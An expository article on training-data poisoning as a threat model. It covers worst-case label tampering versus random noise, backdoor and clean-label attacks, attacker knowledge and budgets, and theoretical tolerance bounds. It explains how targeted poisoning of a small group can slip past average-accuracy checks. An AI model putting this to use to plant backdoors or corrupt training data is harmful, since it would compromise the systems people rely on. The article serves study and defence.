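# Training-data poisoning as a threat model: why worst-case tampering differs from random label noise

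## Random errors and deliberate changes in training data

In training-data poisoning, an attacker deliberately alters the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, so that the finished system fails in a way the attacker wants. The attacker may add, change or remove examples. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers have built such attacks against spam filters, network intrusion detectors, malware classifiers, image recognition systems and models trained on tabular data from healthcare and finance.

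Training data also contain accidental wrong labels, because clerks mistype, experts disagree about hard cases, and sensors fail. The case for treating poisoning as a separate threat rests on the claim that harm depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. If so, an attacker who chose which 2% of labels to change could do harm that random errors in 2% of labels could not.

### Learning from examples

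A training example is one input together with its label. In a hospital, the input might be a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and the label might record whether the patient had a certain disease. A learning algorithm uses many such examples to choose a rule for mapping inputs to labels from a large set of candidates. A candidate can be as simple as a threshold on a single measurement. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and each combination of values for those numbers is a candidate.

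The algorithm needs a criterion for the selection, and the standard one is empirical risk minimisation: choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a survey of the theory, defines it through two quantities. The risk of a rule h is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a fresh input. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has all possible inputs to hand. The empirical risk is the share of mistakes on the m examples in the sample:

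empirical risk of h = (1/m) × (number of examples whose label differs from h's answer)

Empirical risk minimisation uses the second number as a stand-in for the first. The substitution works when the sample is large enough for the variety of candidate rules, and when the examples come independently from the same source that will later supply the real inputs. (Neural-network training usually minimises a smoother penalty than the raw count of mistakes, but the principle carries over.)

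A rule can fit its training set by luck or by memorising it, so a good score there is weak evidence that it will do well on new examples. Developers therefore set some examples aside, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the held-out part. The held-out examples had no influence on the choice of rule, so they are in effect a fresh random sample, and ordinary statistics apply. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the error rate measured on k independent test examples differs from the true rate by ξ or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2kξ²). For 10,000 test examples and a gap of two percentage points, that probability is less than one in 1,000.

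This is a good reason to trust a test set, but the guarantee covers only the average over all inputs, so a rule can score well and still fail on every member of a small group. The guarantee also assumes that the test examples come from an honest source. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning and its defences, traces the threat to machine learning's assumption that training data represent the inputs the model will receive in use, which a poisoner makes false.

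### Where noise ends and poisoning begins

Label noise means wrong labels that arise from error, not from an attacker's choice of examples. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by who selects the examples to corrupt and whether there is a budget fixed in advance. The presence of an adversary is not quite enough to separate the two, because theorists have long studied kinds of noise that involve one.

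Under noise, corruption is part of the process that generates the data. In the models that matter here, each example is independently open to corruption with a fixed probability, called the noise rate. The total number of such examples varies. At a noise rate of 2%, about 20 of 1,000 examples would be open to corruption, but 12 or 30 would not be very surprising.

Both noise models use a biased coin flip for each training example, but they differ in what happens on heads. In random classification noise, the label is flipped. As long as the noise rate is below one half, this leaves the ranking of candidate rules from best to worst unchanged on average. In malicious noise, an adversary may replace the whole example, both input and label, with anything. The adversary may know everything about the learning algorithm and have unlimited computing power, but cannot choose which examples the coin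 flips expose.

A poisoner chooses which training examples to corrupt, up to a set number or share called the poisoning budget, and picks them to do the most damage. Diochnos therefore counts "nasty noise" as poisoning despite its name, because the nasty adversary sees the whole sample before picking which examples to replace. Older papers do not always follow this convention, and some treat what is now called poisoning as an extreme case of noise. When a paper has "malicious" or "nasty" in its title, it is worth checking whether the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt.

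### A rare group among 1,000 records

A small calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patient records belong to a rare group and the other 970 to a common one. All patients within a group have the same correct label, and the learning algorithm predicts the majority label among each group's records. On clean data, its accuracy is 100%.

Random classification noise at a rate of 2% flips about 20 of the 1,000 labels, with an average of 0.6 flips among the 30 rare records. Reversing the prediction for the rare group would take at least 16 flips among its 30 labels. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 16 to 30, of C(30,k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98³⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(30,k) is the number of ways to pick k records out of 30. It comes to about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. Even at a noise rate of 40%, there would be 16 or more flips only about one time in ten. At 2%, the wrong labels therefore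 almost certainly leave the predictions unchanged.

An attacker who can choose which labels to change needs fewer wrong labels than random errors would to reverse a prediction. Flipping the labels of 16 records in the rare group, 1.6% of the data, leaves the group with 16 wrong labels and 14 right ones, which reverses the prediction for the whole group. Accuracy falls to zero for these patients, but overall it falls only from 100% to 97%.

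On the altered records, the correct rule makes 16 mistakes and the reversed rule makes 14, so empirical risk minimisation is working as intended when it picks the reversed rule. A held-out test set with correct labels would show an accuracy of about 97%, which many developers would accept, and only someone who scored the rare group separately would find the failure. If the test labels come from the same tampered file, the reversed rule would tend to score higher than the correct one, because it matches 98.6% of the labels in that file and the correct rule matches 98.4%.

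Malicious noise is a middle case, in which chance selects the records that an adversary can alter. If the adversary could change only labels, a 2% chance of exposing each record would give it an average of 0.6 rare records, too few to do much with. But malicious noise also lets the adversary rewrite inputs, so it can turn any exposed record, from any group, into a counterfeit rare patient with the wrong label. At 2%, there are about 20 counterfeits and about 29 genuine rare records, so the genuine records are still the majority. At 3%, about 30 counterfeits outnumber the 29 genuine records. The ability to rewrite inputs makes up for much of the adversary's inability to choose which records to alter, which is one reason to be careful with the claim that noise is harmless and poisoning is not.

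Diochnos proves a general version of the attack on labels. The inputs are strings of n zeros and ones, drawn uniformly at random, and the candidate rules depend only on how many ones a string contains. Empirical risk minimisation then groups the strings by their number of ones and takes a majority vote on the label in each group. An attacker who wants an error of at least ε picks enough groups to cover slightly more than a share ε of all inputs, and flips just over half the labels in each. If the strings are long enough and the sample is large enough, a budget slightly above ε/2 is sufficient. In the hospital example, a budget of 1.6% similarly produces an error of 3%.

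Both versions make assumptions that favour the attacker. The learning algorithm treats each group separately, whereas most practical models use what they learn about one kind of patient to predict for another, which may reduce the damage or spread it. The attacker also knows which records belong to the rare group and can edit them. Still, the dependence on group size extends beyond this example. Researchers have built subpopulation attacks, which target everyone who shares certain features. NIST reports that these attacks need very little knowledge of the model and only a small number of poisoned examples, in proportion to the size of the group.

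### What a poisoner may be after

An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise a model's overall error on ordinary test data. NIST calls this an availability attack, since a model that errs often enough is useless. Nelson and colleagues designed one of the earliest such attacks, against spam filters. They wrote emails that the filter would learn as spam and filled them with many words that appear in legitimate mail. After training on these emails, the filter began to block legitimate mail.

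A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on inputs chosen beforehand, such as one person's photograph or one malicious file, and to leave results on all other inputs unchanged. NIST discusses subpopulation attacks under this heading, so the attack on the 30 patients counts as targeted, although it targets a group rather than a single case.

A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with an attack called BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. A model with a backdoor can appear normal on inputs without the trigger.

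Attacks with these aims differ greatly in how easily a developer can notice them. Indiscriminate attacks usually show up in standard performance measures, as NIST points out, because they have to lower those measures to succeed. Targeted attacks cause no significant loss of performance, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives this as the reason they are harder to detect. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the danger of poisoning in general, since it tracks the success of indiscriminate attacks but other attackers intend to leave it unchanged.

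Writers disagree about how to classify backdoors. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats them as a special case of targeted poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise divides attacks into indiscriminate and targeted and puts backdoors among the latter. Cinà and colleagues treat indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks as three separate kinds. One practical reason to separate backdoors is that the attacker must act twice, first tampering with the training data and later inserting the trigger into an input when the model is used. The other two kinds of attack work on ordinary inputs.

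Because backdoors need a trigger, they resemble attacks in which the attacker never touches the training data. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a finished model, for instance by changing the look of a stop sign so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a language model processes, such as a web page or document, and the model acts on them. NIST lists both as classes separate from poisoning. It also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

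An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged, so the next unaltered input gets the usual answer. Poisoning puts a fault in the model itself that remains for every user until someone finds it and repairs or retrains the model.

### Origins

Theoretical work on malicious errors in training data predates the first known poisoning attack by about two decades. Valiant's *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* (1985) began the study of learning from examples with such errors. Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) considered the milder case of independent random errors in the labels, and showed that choosing the rule most consistent with the sample still works if fewer than half the labels are wrong on average. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, returned to the worst case. Their main concern was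 faulty teachers, unreliable communication lines and hardware faults that corrupt data unpredictably, rather than sabotage. They modelled these errors as the work of an adversary to avoid assuming that such accidents are well behaved. They also remarked that their results would extend to a stronger adversary, free to modify a fixed fraction of the sample in any manner. Bshouty and co-authors studied an adversary of that sort in 2002 and named the model nasty noise. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues misled a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In the same year, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno and co-authors, classified possible attacks by whether the attacker influences training, what kind of security failure follows, and how specific the target is.

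## What the attacker is assumed to know, change and want

A threat model states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change, and an estimate of the harm from poisoning means little without one. In the hospital example, 16 flipped labels were enough because the attacker could find the 30 rare patients in the file and edit their labels. An attacker who could only add records, or who could not tell which patients were rare, would have needed a different attack and probably more poisoned records.

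*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of learning at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions rather than generate text or images, it lists six capabilities. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and backdoors also require control over test data. Other attackers control the model's parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm, or can send the model queries and read its answers. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from setting the labels of the poisoned examples.

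What the attacker can change also depends on how the victim trains the model. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch, fine-tuning (adapting a model that someone else has already trained) and outsourcing. In the first two cases, the victim runs the training but collects data from outside, and the attacker alters part of those data. A victim who outsources the training hands the data to a contractor and gets back a finished model. A dishonest contractor can tamper with the whole procedure, and the victim never learns which data the contractor used.

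### Adding, altering and removing examples

The kind of change an attacker can make affects how many examples they need. In the hospital example, flipping a label removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one, so 16 flips among the 30 rare records, or 1.6% of the original file, are enough to reverse the vote. Inserting a record only adds a wrong vote, so an attacker who can insert records but not edit them needs 31, or 3.0% of the enlarged file. An attacker who can only remove records cannot reverse the vote, but can at most delete all 30 and leave the algorithm with no evidence about the group.

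Removal gets less attention than the other changes. Vassilev and colleagues mention only inserting and modifying examples when they define control over training data. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) define two threat models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, and only the unbounded one includes removal. In the bounded model, the attacker picks up to n training examples and may shift each input feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. In classification, a label either changes or stays the same. If ε is zero, the attacker can change only labels, and if ν is zero, only inputs. In the unbounded model, the attacker removes up to n examples and replaces them with the same number of arbitrary ones, limited only by the range of values an input can take.

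In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters inputs but the labels stay correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic where someone else does the labelling. For instance, an attacker can submit a file to a platform that collects malware, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label.

Adding correctly labelled records would not help the attacker in the hospital example, because each one adds a vote for the right answer. Clean-label attacks instead exploit models that apply what they learn from one input to similar inputs. In feature collision, the attacker alters a training image so slightly that a person would still give it the same label, but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. The network then tends to give the target the same label as the altered image. Vassilev and colleagues write that clean-label backdoors typically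 need more poisoned examples than backdoors whose attacker sets the labels. They also write that researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the clean-label setting because an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert a few examples with the label they want the target to receive.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, make the opposite assumption, that the attacker can change labels but not inputs. They argue that features can be difficult to contaminate, whereas labels often come from external sources and commonly contain errors. Which restriction is more realistic depends on who supplies the inputs and the labels. A hospital that records test results on its own machines but has contractors code the diagnoses is closer to Gupta and colleagues' case. The malware platform is closer to the case where the attacker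 can change inputs but not labels.

### Shares and counts

A poisoning budget stated as a share of the dataset allows more poisoned records as the dataset grows, unlike one stated as a count. Fifty poisoned records are 5% of a file of 1,000 but 0.005% of a file of a million. A 5% budget would allow 50,000 poisoned records in the larger file.

Limiting the attacker to a share of the training data makes sense when their influence grows with the dataset, as it would for one of 20 hospitals that all contribute records at the same rate. A fixed count is more suitable when the attacker has a limited number of accounts or limited time to edit records. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) uses a share and assumes that fewer than half of the labels are corrupted. Sosnin and colleagues set a maximum count. Gupta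 and colleagues instead look for the smallest number of changed labels that would make the model give one chosen input the label the attacker wants.

### What the attacker can see

Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts, which are the training data, the model (including how the victim trains it) and the test inputs. A white-box attacker knows all three. Many cases fall between full knowledge and none, and Vassilev and colleagues call these grey-box. A grey-box attacker might know the design of a neural network but not its parameters, or might have no access to the training data but be able to collect other data from the same source.

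Authors use "black-box" for different kinds of attacker. Gupta and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees every training example and knows the set of candidate rules, but doesn't know the training procedure, its measure of error or the finished model's parameters. Cinà and colleagues use it for an attacker who has only similar data and a substitute model, although they acknowledge that this is partial knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues would call this second attacker grey-box. Checking what an attacker knows and has is safer than relying on the label.

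The definition used by Gupta and colleagues also shows that hiding part of the system from the attacker does not necessarily make an estimate less cautious. Their candidate rules are linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They count the fewest label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target input the desired one. The attacker cannot see which classifier training will choose, but the count assumes it will be one that the attacker wants. Training might instead choose a classifier that fits the same labels and still gets the target right, so a real attacker could need more changes than this minimum.

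Researchers have paid less attention to whether the attacker knows the test inputs. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks need this knowledge to work as intended, although earlier papers had not said so. An attack designed around one input may fail on another from the same class. Some attackers know the input in advance, such as the loan applicant in an example from Gupta and colleagues, who poisons the data so that the model approves their own application. Someone who wants a camera to misidentify them next month knows their own face, but not the exact image that the camera will record.

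Threat models also differ in when the attacker acts. Diochnos describes poisoning as mainly an offline threat, in which the attacker works on a dataset that already exists. In his adversarial noise models, the attacker acts while the data are being generated and may base each decision on earlier examples and alterations. When deciding whether to alter the 200th of 1,000 patient records, this attacker cannot know how many rare patients will be among the remaining 800.

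Finally, threat models differ in whether the attacker knows the learner's random choices. Neural-network training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker knows both, along with the parameter values at every step of training. In the setting Horváth and colleagues study, the learner briefly trains several small models, called proxies, to judge which examples to use. The corrupted labels may depend on the data in any way, but the attacker has to choose them before the learner makes the random choices that shape the proxies, so it cannot know those choices.

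An attacker who knows these choices can tailor the data to them, whereas one who does not must find alterations that do harm on average. Write J(D̃, s) for the harm when the altered dataset is D̃ and the random choices are s. Then:

max over D̃ of [average over s of J(D̃, s)] ≤ average over s of [max over D̃ of J(D̃, s)]

An attacker who sees the random numbers used in training before acting can do at least as well, on average, as one who must commit first. A defence that relies on randomness may therefore lose some of its value if the attacker can predict those numbers. Assuming they are known in advance also simplifies the analysis, but it limits what the result covers. A certificate from Sosnin and colleagues applies to only one starting point and one order of examples, so a developer who retrains with different ones needs a new certificate.

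### Limits set by the need to go unnoticed

An attacker who can change a lot may still hold back to avoid detection. The dishonest contractor must return a model accurate enough to pass the victim's checks. A poisoner who alters data has to get past sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training. Vassilev and colleagues note that sanitisation works better against backdoors when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, so attackers face a trade-off between success and detection. Nelson and colleagues proposed leaving out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training set. This makes indiscriminate attacks harder, but a targeted attacker may not need examples that lower overall accuracy.

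Formal threat models usually replace the detector with a simpler constraint, such as a small budget or a small ε. These constraints are imperfect substitutes because a small shift in one blood test could make a record medically impossible given the patient's other results, and an invented record far from any real one might look ordinary to a clerk.

Horváth and colleagues, by contrast, assume for their main claims that the corrupted examples stand out. Across all pairs of one corrupted and one clean example, they require the corrupted one to have the larger error under a briefly trained model at least three-quarters of the time. They find that uniform random flips on standard image datasets meet this condition, as do human labelling errors on one of those datasets. An attacker who mislabelled only borderline cases, where a wrong label is less surprising, might not meet it. The threat model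 allows almost half the labels to be corrupted, but this condition limits which corruptions it covers.

The table compares six published sets of assumptions. Two are noise models from Diochnos, included to show what changes when the adversary cannot choose the examples.

| Threat model | What the adversary may change | Limit | Who picks the examples | What the adversary can see | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
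| Malicious classification noise (Diochnos) | Labels | Fixed chance of exposure for each example, below one half | Chance | Earlier examples and alterations | High error on ordinary inputs |
| Malicious noise (Diochnos) | Inputs and labels | Fixed chance of exposure for each example | Chance | Earlier examples and alterations | High error on ordinary inputs |
| Label contamination (Horváth and colleagues) | Labels | A share below one half | Adversary | The data, but not the learner's later random choices | Any |
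| Targeted relabelling (Gupta and colleagues) | Labels | A count, to be made as small as possible | Adversary | The data and the set of candidate rules, but not the training procedure | A chosen label for one test input |
| Bounded changes (Sosnin and colleagues) | Inputs and labels, within set distances | Up to n examples | Adversary | Everything, including the learner's random choices | Overall error, chosen inputs or a backdoor |
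| Free replacement (Sosnin and colleagues) | Whole examples | Up to n examples | Adversary | Everything, including the learner's random choices | Overall error, chosen inputs or a backdoor |

Some of these adversaries are strictly stronger than others. For example, malicious noise allows everything that malicious classification noise allows at the same rate of exposure. Most pairs can't be ranked this way. Gupta and colleagues' attacker knows less about how training works than Horváth and colleagues' attacker, but targets a specific test input. A 2% tolerance under one of these models is therefore not directly comparable to a 2% tolerance under another.

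### The argument for assuming the worst case

Developers usually have to settle on a training procedure before they know what attack they will face. The attacker can then study the procedure, or guess at it, and pick the alteration that does the most harm. Sosnin and colleagues express the result of this sequence as a maximum:

worst-case harm = max of J(M(D̃)), over every altered dataset D̃ that the threat model allows

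Here M is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model, and J measures the attacker's success, for instance by counting errors on a test set. The developer chooses M and the attacker chooses D̃.

Testing a model with random label errors estimates the average harm, which can be far below the maximum. There are about 4 × 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 of the 1,000 patient records. Only about one in 3 × 10²⁶ of these choices puts all 16 in the rare group, as the attack requires. A developer who tried a billion random choices would almost certainly conclude that 16 wrong labels do no harm.

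Testing with known attacks is better, but it also samples only part of what the attacker could do. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, draw a comparison with early modern cryptography, when people trusted an algorithm because of informal arguments until someone broke it with a new attack. Cryptographers now define security against every adversary with specified powers and realistic computing resources, whatever its strategy. Villa and colleagues apply this approach to AI systems, stating the adversary's powers as a set of switches, including one for injecting training data and one for seeing the model. They also treat a system's behaviour when nobody is attacking separately from its behaviour under attack, so good performance without an attack cannot substitute for good performance under one.

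Past defences against evasion support this argument. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences with attacks adapted to them. Vassilev and colleagues give more limited evidence for poisoning, which is a different problem. They cite Severi and colleagues, who found that some established methods for removing poisoned examples did not work against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Most backdoor defences had been designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

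A defence needs some assumptions about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without them, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A mark that appears on many images of one class, for example, might be a planted trigger or a genuine sign of that class. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assumed that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data, and used that assumption to build a method for finding it. Any worst case is defined by a threat model, and an attacker who falls outside that model can do more harm.

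### Objections and replies

Full knowledge is a strong assumption. An attacker may never see the training file, and if they act early enough, the developer may not have chosen a model yet. Free choice of which examples to change is also a strong assumption, because someone who contributes records to a shared dataset can usually change only their own. Researchers who use white-box attacks acknowledge the problem. Cinà and colleagues write that the setting does not always represent practical cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call its assumptions very strong. Planning for an unrealistic attacker also has drawbacks. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single example, can protect against targeted poisoning, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may reduce accuracy.

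An attacker without access to the victim's system can make up for the missing knowledge by collecting similar data, training a substitute model on them and designing a white-box attack against the substitute. The attacker then uses the resulting examples against the victim. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks transfer with high probability under some mild conditions, and that most black-box poisoning attacks work this way. Demontis and colleagues identified two main influences on transfer, the vulnerability of the victim's model and the complexity of the substitute, and the attacker controls only the second.

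This is a good answer to the objection about knowledge, at least where similar data are easy to get, but it does not answer the objection about free choice. An attacker can use a substitute model to find which records would be most useful to change, but still needs a way to change them. In the hospital example, an attacker with similar data from another hospital could work out that the rare group is a good target and still have no way to edit the 30 records.

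A different reply applies to worst-case bounds. A weaker attacker can produce only some of the altered datasets that a stronger attacker can produce, and the maximum over part of a set is never larger than the maximum over the whole. If no attacker who can replace any 20 examples can do serious harm, then neither can one who controls 20 particular examples. Ignorance does not change this, since an attacker who knows nothing could at best stumble on the most harmful choice. For the same measure of harm:

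harm from a real attacker ≤ worst-case harm ≤ certified bound

A low certified bound is therefore reassuring even if the assumed attacker is unrealistic. A high bound is hard to interpret, because the worst case may really be bad or the method may be too pessimistic. Sosnin and colleagues point out that earlier methods for neural networks can be so conservative that their bounds are useless. Their own method closes the gap between the bound and the worst case by computing the worst case exactly, but it takes a lot of computation and they demonstrate it on small, linear models. Closing the gap between the worst case and what real attackers would do requires information about those attackers, which computation can't provide.

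Real attackers also have to find the harmful alteration. Gupta and colleagues prove that, even with linear classifiers, it is NP-complete to decide whether their attacker could succeed with fewer than a given number of label changes, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. However, an attack can work without being the best possible one, and the same difficulty prevents defenders from calculating exactly how exposed they are.

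The remaining objection is mostly about the budget and who chooses the examples. A bound for 20 altered records gives no protection against an attacker who can alter 40. The right number for a particular hospital depends on who can write to its records and how many changes would go unnoticed, which the mathematics cannot determine. The problem applies more strictly to attack experiments than to certificates. If an attack succeeds only when the attacker can edit any record in the file, its success is evidence of what people with that access can do, but little evidence of what an outsider could do by adding a few records.

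## What proofs show about how much corruption a learner can bear

For idealised learners, mathematicians can work out how much an attacker gains by choosing which examples to corrupt. Most results concern the highest noise rate or poisoning budget at which a learning algorithm can still find, with high probability, a rule whose error on clean inputs is below a target ε. That limit can be almost one half or only a small fraction of ε, depending on what the adversary may do.

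### Random noise costs data

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a share r of clean inputs, and random classification noise flips each label with probability η. The rule can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the label is honest and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)r, or the noise has flipped the label and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − r). Adding the two gives:

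disagreement with noisy labels = (1 − η)r + η(1 − r) = η + (1 − 2η)r

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so a rule with a larger true error also has a larger disagreement rate, even when heavy noise makes all the rates high. At 40% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 42%, and a rule with a true error of 20% disagrees with 44%.

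The noise does shrink the gaps between rules, so the learner needs a larger sample to tell them apart reliably. The last two rules were ten percentage points apart on clean data and are now two points apart. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of examples needed to measure a rate grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. Noise at rate η multiplies every gap by 1 − 2η, so it multiplies the required sample by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 1.09 at 2% noise, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

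Diochnos derives the full bound, which goes back to Angluin and Laird. If the correct rule is one of |H| candidates, empirical risk minimisation finds a rule with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples m satisfies:

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 8,500 examples as the noise approaches zero, 9,200 at 2% noise and 212,000 at 40%. For an infinite set of candidate rules, a quantity based on the VC dimension replaces ln|H|. The VC dimension measures how rich a set of rules is by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. It is three for straight lines that divide a plane into two classes.

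The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and no other rule disagrees with fewer, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is a good estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits on η, and stops when some rule disagrees with few enough labels to justify the current limit.

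More data can overcome random noise statistically, but finding the rule with the fewest mistakes may still take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that finding it is NP-hard for rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present together, although a different algorithm learns those rules quickly. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parity rules, which depend on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, under random noise, and some cryptographic systems rely on there being none.

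Real labelling errors are also more common on hard cases than on easy ones. If the label of an input x is flipped with probability η(x), the same derivation shows that each input a rule gets wrong adds to its disagreement rate in proportion to 1 − 2η(x). As long as η(x) is below one half everywhere, the correct rule still ranks first, though the order of the others may change. If more than half the labels are wrong for some kind of input, the contribution becomes negative, and a rule scores better by getting those inputs wrong.

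### A malicious noise rate that no sample size can overcome

The limit is far lower under malicious noise, where an adversary may rewrite examples selected at random. Kearns and Li proved that if the learner must work for any distribution of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate η reaches ε/(1 + ε). Diochnos gives a short version of the proof, which is easy to follow with a target error of ε = 0.05.

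The argument uses only two inputs, u and v, which make up 95% and 5% of clean data. Two candidate rules both label u positive, but the first labels v positive and the second labels it negative. The learner has to work out which rule is correct. Mislabeling v alone gives an error of 5%, which is too high to meet the target, so the learner has to get v right.

Whenever chance exposes an example, the adversary replaces it with v and the wrong label. The learner therefore receives:

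- u, labelled positive, with probability (1 − η) × 0.95
- v with the correct label, with probability (1 − η) × 0.05
- v with the wrong label, with probability η

For v to appear equally often with each label, the adversary needs (1 − η) × 0.05 = η, which gives η = 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%. The learner then receives u 90.5% of the time and v 4.76% of the time with each label.

These probabilities are the same whichever rule is correct, so even an unlimited sample contains no information about which rule that is. An algorithm that chose the first rule 99% of the time would fail 99% of the time if that rule were wrong. At a higher noise rate, the adversary can still make the rules indistinguishable by leaving some exposed examples unchanged.

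A learner can recover from 40% random noise with 25 times as much data, but no amount of data guarantees an error below 5% at 4.76% malicious noise. A stricter target lowers this limit, to 0.99% for an error below 1%.

The proof also shows that the damage is limited. The learner may be wrong about v, but v accounts for only 5% of inputs. Solving the same equation for the error shows that malicious noise at rate η can force an error of η/(1 − η), which is only slightly more than η when η is small. But all of the error falls on one kind of input, much as it fell on the 30 rare patients in the opening example.

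### Which of the adversary's powers does the damage

Kearns and Li's adversary can change inputs as well as labels. In malicious classification noise, the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples. Sloan proved that this adversary makes learning no harder for empirical risk minimisation than random label noise at the same rate, if the correct rule is among the candidates.

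The adversary can do no better than to flip every exposed label, which produces ordinary random classification noise. Any other strategy amounts to restoring some of those labels. Each restored label removes one mistake from the correct rule's count and either removes one from a bad rule's count or adds one to it, so the correct rule's lead stays the same or grows by two. The sample-size bound for random noise therefore applies unchanged, and Diochnos remarks that the name "malicious" is a little paradoxical here.

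The outcome is very different if the adversary can choose which labels to change, as in Diochnos's attack on rules that count the ones in a string of zeros and ones. Among strings of 10,000 digits, 5.6% have between 4,997 and 5,003 ones, and these form seven groups of almost equal size, one for each count. An attacker who flips slightly more than half the labels in each group changes about 2.8% of all labels. Empirical risk minimisation then gets all seven groups wrong, for an error of 5.6%. Diochnos's attacker therefore needs to change only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels to cause an error of ε.

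By Diochnos's formulas, ten million examples are enough to compare the two adversaries directly at a target error of 5% and 95% confidence. Empirical risk minimisation meets the target if 3% of the labels are exposed at random, whatever the adversary does with them, but misses it if the attacker can choose which 3% to change. The attacker needs to flip about 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 labels in each of the seven groups, and random exposure makes only about 2,400 available in each group.

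A version of the two-input argument gives the corresponding limit for nasty noise with a budget of η. Suppose the input v makes up a share 2η of the clean data. The adversary relabels half of these examples, so v appears equally often with each label and the learner cannot tell which is right. The forced error is 2η, compared with η/(1 − η) for malicious noise. At η = 5%, the limits are 10% for nasty noise and 5.3% for malicious noise, and at η = 20% they are 40% and 25%. Nasty noise does more damage because each relabelled example adds a wrong label and removes a correct one. Both limits are the best that deterministic rules can achieve, and rules that randomise some predictions can improve on them.

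The table gives the corruption rate at which a 5% error target becomes unreachable for some data distribution, assuming the correct rule is among the candidates.

| What the adversary may change | Chance picks the examples | The adversary picks the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 50% | 2.5% |
| Inputs and labels | 4.76% | 2.5% |

An adversary can do serious damage if it can add wrong labels to one kind of input until they match or outnumber the correct ones. It can do this either by choosing which examples to relabel or by replacing the examples it has access to with mislabeled inputs of that kind. If it can freely choose which examples to relabel, also being able to rewrite inputs does not further reduce the amount of corruption a learner can tolerate. An adversary that can do neither causes no more damage than random label flips.

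These arguments don't depend on intent. A hospital clerk who misreads the code for one rare diagnosis more than half the time produces the same kind of data as an attacker who targets that diagnosis. The proofs therefore support the claim that wrong labels concentrated on one kind of input harm accuracy far more than the same number spread evenly, which is narrower than the claim that poisoning is worse than noise. Independent errors almost never concentrate this way, but systematic ones can.

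### When malicious and nasty noise differ

The nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample before it acts. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) compared such adversaries with ones that must choose a corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. They proved that seeing the sample gives an adversary little advantage against statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages.

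Whether the adversary sees the sample can matter for other algorithms. For example, if an algorithm checks whether the number of ones in a sample is a multiple of 100, an adversary who sees the sample can change the answer with a few edits, while one who acts in advance has almost no influence. Blanc and colleagues showed that when the adversary can only add examples, collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it is a general remedy. Blanc and Valiant later proved more generally that adversaries who see the sample are no harder to handle than those who do not.

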